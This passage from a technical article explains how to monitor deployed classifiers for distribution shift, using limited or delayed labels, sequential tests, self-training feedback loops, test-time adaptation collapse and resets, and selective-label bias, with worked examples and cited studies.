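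The margin is about 6.7 points, though, slightly worse than for a purely random audit. Concentrating on uncertain items helps only if most of the errors are among them, and after this shift most are elsewhere.

Pham and colleagues warn that choosing which items to label by a metric such as the classifier's confidence makes a monitor vulnerable to changes in the data or the model. Their method, CDSeer, chooses items without using the classifier. It groups recent items into clusters of similar inputs and draws a few from each cluster for experts, who need to label at most about 1% of items. It then spreads these labels to similar items and trains a second model, the "inspector", on the result. CDSeer raises an alarm when disagreement between the inspector and the classifier increases.

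The inspector learns from new labels, so it can reveal a change of meaning that the second models in the previous section would miss. Pham and colleagues point out that it cannot do this until it is first retrained in operation, because it starts out trained on the old data. On Ericsson's internal data, CDSeer used 99% fewer labels than the previous best method that used partial labels, and its precision was 57.1% better. It performed comparably to a detector with every label. But CDSeer assumes that similar items usually belong to the same class, so its inspector would make many mistakes where classes overlap as much as in the running example.

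Another way to use fewer labels is to request them only when something looks suspicious. *Request-and-Reverify* uses two layers of tests, and the second uses requested labels to check the alarms of the first. This removes many false alarms but cannot detect a change that the first layer missed, so an operator worried about such changes also needs a small, continuous random audit.

### Late labels and repeated checks

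Many true labels become available without anyone having to label the data, but they arrive late. Solozobov gives delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. These labels show only how accurate the classifier was on old data, not what has happened since. Solozobov therefore recommends regular labelled audits for the changes that label-free measures cannot detect.

The labels that arrive first may also be misleading. A loan that defaults after three months is labeled then, but a loan can't be labeled as fully repaid until it ends, so nearly all the labeled loans among recent ones would be defaults. An operator can avoid this bias by waiting until every loan issued in a given month has an outcome, or by paying to have a random sample investigated early.

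An operator who receives labels one at a time will want to check the result after each one. Repeating an ordinary test at the 5% level this way would cause false alarms far more than 5% of the time. Solozobov points to sequential methods that stay valid no matter how often the operator checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which uses true labels, is one of these methods.

In a simple version, the operator tolerates a rise of five percentage points in the error rate, from 15.9% to 20.9%. The monitor keeps a score of the evidence for a larger rise, starting at 1. Each wrong decision in the audit multiplies the score by 1.58, each right one multiplies it by 0.85, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. The factors come from comparing an error rate of 32.9% with one of 20.9%. While the true error rate stays at or below 20.9%, the chance of an alarm is at most 5%, however long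 the audit continues.

This test needs about 80 labels on average to detect that class 1 has moved to N(0,1), and about nine to detect that the classes have swapped meaning. At five random audits a day, 80 labels take 16 days to sample. If each label takes 60 days to arrive, the alarm for the class 1 move would come about 76 days after the shift. Label-free monitors are useful during this period because an early warning can justify paying for faster labels.

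This test also records only whether the classifier was right on each item. By design, it ignores shifts that leave the error rate at or below the tolerated level. With these factors, it may also miss a rise to between 20.9% and about 26.6%, because the evidence then tends to shrink. Replacing the 32.9% comparison rate with one closer to 20.9% would narrow this range, but the test would then need more labels to detect a large rise. Overall accuracy can hide changes in particular groups, because an increase in one group's errors can offset a decrease in another's. Auditing each group separately addresses this, but each audit needs its own labels.

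## What happens when self-labelled data are fed back

Sorting a batch by predicted label introduces an error into the monitor's measurement, but the error does not grow from this sorting alone, because the next comparison uses the same reference data and the same classifier. In the running example, the monitor measures a distance of 0.247 for class 1 instead of 0.383. Bias accumulates only if the predicted labels affect later comparisons. This happens when accepted batches are added to the reference data, when the classifier learns from its own labels, or when its decisions determine which true labels are observed.

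### How slow drift becomes the new normal

A monitor that uses outdated reference data keeps raising alarms about harmless changes, so operators have good reason to update the data. The easiest way is to add every batch that passes the monitor's check. But passing shows only that a batch resembles the current reference data, which may already contain drift.

Suppose class 1 in the running example moves down by 0.1 with every batch, so the average of all inputs falls by 0.05 each time. The monitor raises an alarm when a batch's average differs from the reference average by more than 0.12, and the batches are large enough that chance differences are negligible. The table gives the difference under three policies, assuming the operator accepts every batch. The growing reference starts with one batch of original data and keeps all data added to it.

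| Batch | True accuracy | Fixed reference | Growing reference | Previous batch as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.9% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 78.4% | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 67.1% | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 50.0% | 1.00 | 0.525 | 0.05 |

With a fixed reference, the monitor raises an alarm at the third batch. With a growing reference, the alarm comes one batch later, and in the long run the monitor measures only about half of the total drift. If each batch replaces the previous one as the reference, the monitor never raises an alarm, even when class 1 lies on top of class 0.

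Many systems instead use a moving average, which gives the newest batch a weight of α and the old reference a weight of 1 − α. Under steady drift, the difference between the newest batch and the reference levels off at the drift per batch divided by α. Suppose the drift is 0.05 per batch and the alarm threshold is 0.12. If α is 0.5, the difference levels off at 0.10 and the monitor raises no alarm, but if α is 0.1, the difference passes the threshold at the third batch. Drift that is slower per batch than α times the threshold never triggers the alarm, however large the total drift becomes.

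A class-by-class reference also takes in the predicted labels of new items. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) analyses a similar process. Its model classifier stores the mean and variance of two normally distributed classes. It labels each new batch, then moves each stored mean a fraction α of the way towards the average of the items with that label. The classifier starts out perfect, and the simulation deliberately labels some class 1 items as 0.

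Suppose a share ε of the items labelled 0 belong to class 1 and are typical of that class. The stored mean of class 0 then settles a share ε of the way towards the mean of class 1. If the true means are −1 and +1 and ε is 10%, it settles at −0.8. A constant share of errors therefore shifts the stored mean by only a limited amount. For the classifier to collapse, ε must keep rising until every item is labelled 0 and the stored class 0 describes the whole data set. Hoang and colleagues choose ε rather than deriving it from a classifier's behaviour, so their analysis gives a condition for collapse but doesn't show which real classifiers will meet it.

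### Retraining on predicted labels

In self-training, a classifier labels new data and then learns from those labels. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) defines one step as choosing the new classifier that best fits the old classifier's labels on the new inputs.

Suppose the classifier in the running example assigns each item to the class with the nearer mean, which gives the usual threshold of 0. After the data change, it labels the new items, recalculates both means from those labels, and repeats both steps until the threshold stops moving.

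| Change after deployment | Accuracy without retraining | Accuracy after self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes move up by 2 | 57.9% | 84.1% |
| Class 1 moves to N(0,1) | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Class 1 moves onto class 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Classes swap meaning | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Class 1 grows to 90% | 84.1% | 66.4% |

Self-training corrects completely for the first shift and reaches the best possible accuracy after the second. But when class 1 grows, which is harmless without self-training, self-training causes a serious loss of accuracy. The items below 0 now include many from class 1, and these raise the stored mean of class 0. The threshold rises to 0.23 after one round and eventually to 0.66, although the best threshold would be about −1.1. The share of items assigned to class 1 falls from 77.3% to 57.3%, although 90% belong there.

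Developers often try to prevent this by training only on confident labels. If training excludes all items within 0.5 of the classifier's threshold, the first round moves the threshold to 0.13 instead of 0.23, which is a smaller shift but still in the wrong direction.

The standard term for a network overfitting to its own wrong labels is confirmation bias. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels for only a few images and the network's own class probabilities as labels for the rest. All the images came from the same collection, so there was no distribution shift. The error rate on validation images was 52.4% with 500 true labels and 11.4% with 4,000. With 500, the network also grew more certain of its wrong predictions during training.

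Two safeguards together reduced the error with 500 labels to 13.7%, but either one alone left it above 30%. One, called mixup, trains the network on blends of two images and their labels, which makes it less confident. The other puts at least 16 images with true labels into every training batch of 100.

The same study is also good evidence for self-training. After further adjustments, the network with 500 true labels had a test error of 8.8%, compared with 43.6% for a network trained on the true labels alone. The unlabelled images were useful once something limited the effect of the early mistakes. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) likewise finds that the accuracy of the labels early in training affects the strength of confirmation bias, and that the bias is worse with fewer true labels.

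Self-training can also improve a model's overall performance while distorting the class proportions. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studies models whose outputs end up in later training data, and gives consistent calibration as the condition for stability. If 60% of a set of ambiguous inputs belong to class 1, a classifier that always picks the likelier class labels all of them 1, and a model trained on those labels learns a share of 100%. A classifier that samples each label according to its probabilities preserves the correct 60%, although more of its individual labels are wrong. In the study's experiments on images and text, models that behaved more like the sampling classifier were often better calibrated and more stable.

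### What theory says about gradual shifts

Self-training is more likely to work if the data change in small steps and the classifier adapts at each one, because most of its decisions are then still right when it labels each new batch. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves a version of this. Under its assumptions, a classifier that starts with a loss of α₀ (a measure of error, unrelated to the moving-average weight) has an error of at most α₀ e^(cT) after T steps, where c is a constant. A classifier that adapts directly to the final data may get every item wrong after a shift equal to two steps.

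This guarantee weakens quickly because each step can multiply the loss by a constant factor. If that factor were 2, an initial loss of 1% could grow to 32% after five steps. In the study's example, the error grows exponentially even with unlimited unlabelled data. The error stays at zero only when the classes are fully separable and the data is unlimited.

Self-training is therefore safer for a limited number of steps when the classifier starts out accurate and the data change gradually, but a deployed system may run for thousands of steps. Monitors that compare new data with a rolling reference miss gradual change, so they are less useful in the conditions that favour self-training.

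### Collapse during test-time adaptation

In test-time adaptation, a network adjusts its parameters with every batch of unlabelled data it receives. Adaptation often raises accuracy at first, but over long periods errors can build up until the network assigns nearly all inputs to a few classes, a failure researchers call model collapse.

A common defence uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, and the teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's, usually with a weight of 0.999 on the teacher's old values. Averaging makes the labels steadier, but the teacher still changes as the student does. At that weight, the original network's share of the average falls to 37% after 1,000 updates and below 1% after 5,000.

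In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) compared this with a teacher that never changes. They ran through ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs, either once or 20 times. The student trained to match the teacher's predictions on altered versions of the same images. The unadapted network was 18.0% accurate.

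| Teacher | One pass | Twenty passes |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average of the student | 27.3% | 7.9% |
| Frozen | 28.8% | 31.3% |

A single pass would have shown almost no difference. When the teacher is a moving average of the student, a worse student makes a worse teacher, which then gives the student worse labels. A frozen teacher also makes mistakes on the new data, but they do not compound.

Sójka and colleagues then froze the teacher in four published methods and tested each on five long streams with two batch sizes. The original methods ended at least one percentage point below the unadapted network in 21 of 40 cases, and the frozen versions did so in 3. However, freezing lowered the accuracy of CoTTA, one of the four methods, from 52.8% to 35.4% on the long ImageNet-C stream, because the student could no longer adapt as far. A teacher updated by a very slow moving average, with a weight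 of 0.9999, was more accurate than the frozen teacher over 20 passes but much less accurate over 100.

The kind of stream also matters. Hoang and colleagues found that RoTTA, another of the four, became worse than the unadapted network during 20 passes through corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Sójka and colleagues measured over 82% accuracy for RoTTA on 20 passes through a similar stream, compared with 56.5% for the unadapted network. A few classes dominated each batch in Hoang and colleagues' streams, which may explain much of the difference.

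### Resets and alarms

The simplest fix for collapse is to restore the original network at regular intervals, as *RDumb* (2023) proposes. This works because the underlying method, ETA, adapts quickly after each reset. But a scheduled reset can come too late to prevent damage, or so early that it discards useful adaptation.

ASR, the method in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026), instead triggers a reset when the network's predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. It compares the concentration in each batch with a moving average of past values, then resets only the layers nearest the output, resetting more of them the further the concentration exceeds the average. ASR allows no tolerance above the average, so it does not have the blind spot of the rolling reference above. Once the average has settled, even a slow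 rise in concentration puts the current value above it and triggers a reset.

The methods were tested on a benchmark in which corruptions of ImageNet photographs gradually merge into one another. The table shows their average accuracy at each of the benchmark's three levels of difficulty.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
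| ETA with regular resets | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |

ETA leaves out items with low-confidence predictions, but this filtering alone did not prevent collapse at the hardest level. Adaptation helped greatly at the two easier levels, and with resets it helped at all three.

Lim and colleagues acknowledge that, without labels, nobody can tell whether concentrated predictions come from collapse or from data in which a few classes are more common. They argue that this hardly matters for ASR, because training on one-sided predictions is risky either way. In one test, a lower threshold caused more unnecessary resets but improved accuracy. A reset is therefore not evidence of failure, and an operator cannot use it to judge whether the classifier is still accurate.

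*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas to a network that keeps changing and has no new labels. The monitor flags items on which the network is uncertain. From the share of new items flagged, it subtracts the share of reference items that were flagged even though the network had classified them correctly. If it flags 40% of new items and these false flags made up 10% of the reference items, the error rate on the new items is at least 30%, provided false flags are no more common among them. The monitor raises an alarm when a cautious estimate of this minimum, averaged over the whole run, exceeds the original error rate by more than a set tolerance.

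Adaptation can make a network more confident without making it more accurate, so after each update the monitor recalculates the uncertainty threshold by running the current network on 1,000 labelled reference items. To test the monitor on a collapse, Schirmer and colleagues set the learning rate far too high, and the network soon assigned every image to one class. The monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards, probably because a collapsed network also misclassifies the reference items, which makes the new threshold flag nearly everything.

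The assumption is that false flags are no more common in operation than on the reference data, after allowing for errors that the monitor misses. It held in nearly all the experiments after a short initial period, but checking it requires true labels for the operational data. Schirmer and colleagues also warn that the alarm may come too late where a delay would do much more harm than a false alarm.

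### When decisions determine which labels arrive

A classifier can bias its own monitoring even if every recorded label is correct. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) describes a loop in which the decision determines which new data become available for training or validation. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

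In the running example, suppose class 1 is applicants who would repay and the bank lends when the input exceeds 0. After class 1 moves to N(0,1), 75.9% of the loans the bank grants are repaid, so it would estimate its accuracy from its records as 75.9%, when the true figure is 67.1%. Those records omit its errors on refused applicants, 37.3% of whom would now have repaid.

The records can also miss a change entirely. Suppose half of the refused applicants would now repay, while nothing changes among those who get loans. Overall accuracy is again 67.1%, but accuracy measured from the repayment records is 84.1% however long the bank waits. Retraining on these records gives the bank no evidence against its old rule for refusals. If it raises the threshold to 0.5 after a bad year, it also stops receiving the labels that could show the increase was a mistake.

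The loop disappears if cases enter the data regardless of the decision. The bank could lend to a random 5% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. For every 1,000 such applicants, this gives 50 labels. About 8 of those 50 loans would be repaid under the original conditions and about 25 after the change just described, which is a far larger difference than chance would explain. Doctors can rarely withhold treatment at random to get a label, but a hospital could give a definitive test to a random sample of the patients a classifier has cleared.

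In medicine, a decision may also change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the example of a model that predicts mortality. If a high-risk prediction leads to treatment that saves the patient, the prediction will look wrong in the records. A model retrained on such records may learn that inputs like this patient's indicate low risk.

The best figures for this kind of loop come from *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which simulated a recommendation platform rather than a hospital. Each positive decision raised the probability of a positive outcome by 20%, and each negative decision lowered it by the same amount. The model started without bias and was regularly retrained on the resulting outcomes. Its error relative to people's original preferences grew to about 0.2 for one group and −0.2 for the other, then levelled off after roughly 10,000 steps, leaving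 a lasting bias.

There is less evidence from clinical models. Khattak, Subasri and colleagues (2023) warn in *MLHOps*, a survey of machine learning in healthcare, that retraining loops can amplify errors and increase false positives, but they give no figures. They also report that clinical models have generally been locked after approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, or updated only once. A locked model cannot be trained on its own mistakes, but its predictions can still influence treatment and therefore the labels.

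### What the safeguards cost

A frozen reference set prevents slow drift from becoming part of the baseline, but it never adjusts to harmless change. If class 1 permanently grows to 90% in the running example, the distance computed over all inputs stays at 0.273 and the monitor keeps raising alarms. Operators may learn to ignore these alarms and miss a later, harmful shift. Keeping a rolling reference alongside the frozen one helps to separate sudden changes from old ones, but it gives operators a second set of alarms to interpret.

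A labelled set held out from before deployment can reveal that self-training has changed the classifier, but only labels for new data can show whether the classifier has improved. When self-training damages the classifier by moving its threshold to 0.66, accuracy on the old data falls from 84.1% to 79.2%, a drop that 1,000 labelled items would usually be enough to detect. Accuracy on the old data falls even further, to 57.9%, when both classes move up by 2 and self-training repairs the classifier.

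Resets limit how long errors can build up, but they also erase what the network has learned. Lim and colleagues measured this by adding ASR to ROID, a stronger adaptation method than ETA. At the hardest level, accuracy was 21.4% with the full method, 17.2% with resets at fixed intervals and 16.0% when every reset restored the whole network. Resetting also doesn't help if the original classifier no longer suits the data.

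The strictest safeguard is to add an item to the reference data only if a person has labelled it, as in a random audit. This keeps the classifier's unchecked decisions out of the reference used to monitor later data, but the reference then grows only as fast as people can label. At five audited items a day, collecting 500 new items takes 100 days, and across 43 types of road sign that is an average of fewer than 12 per type.
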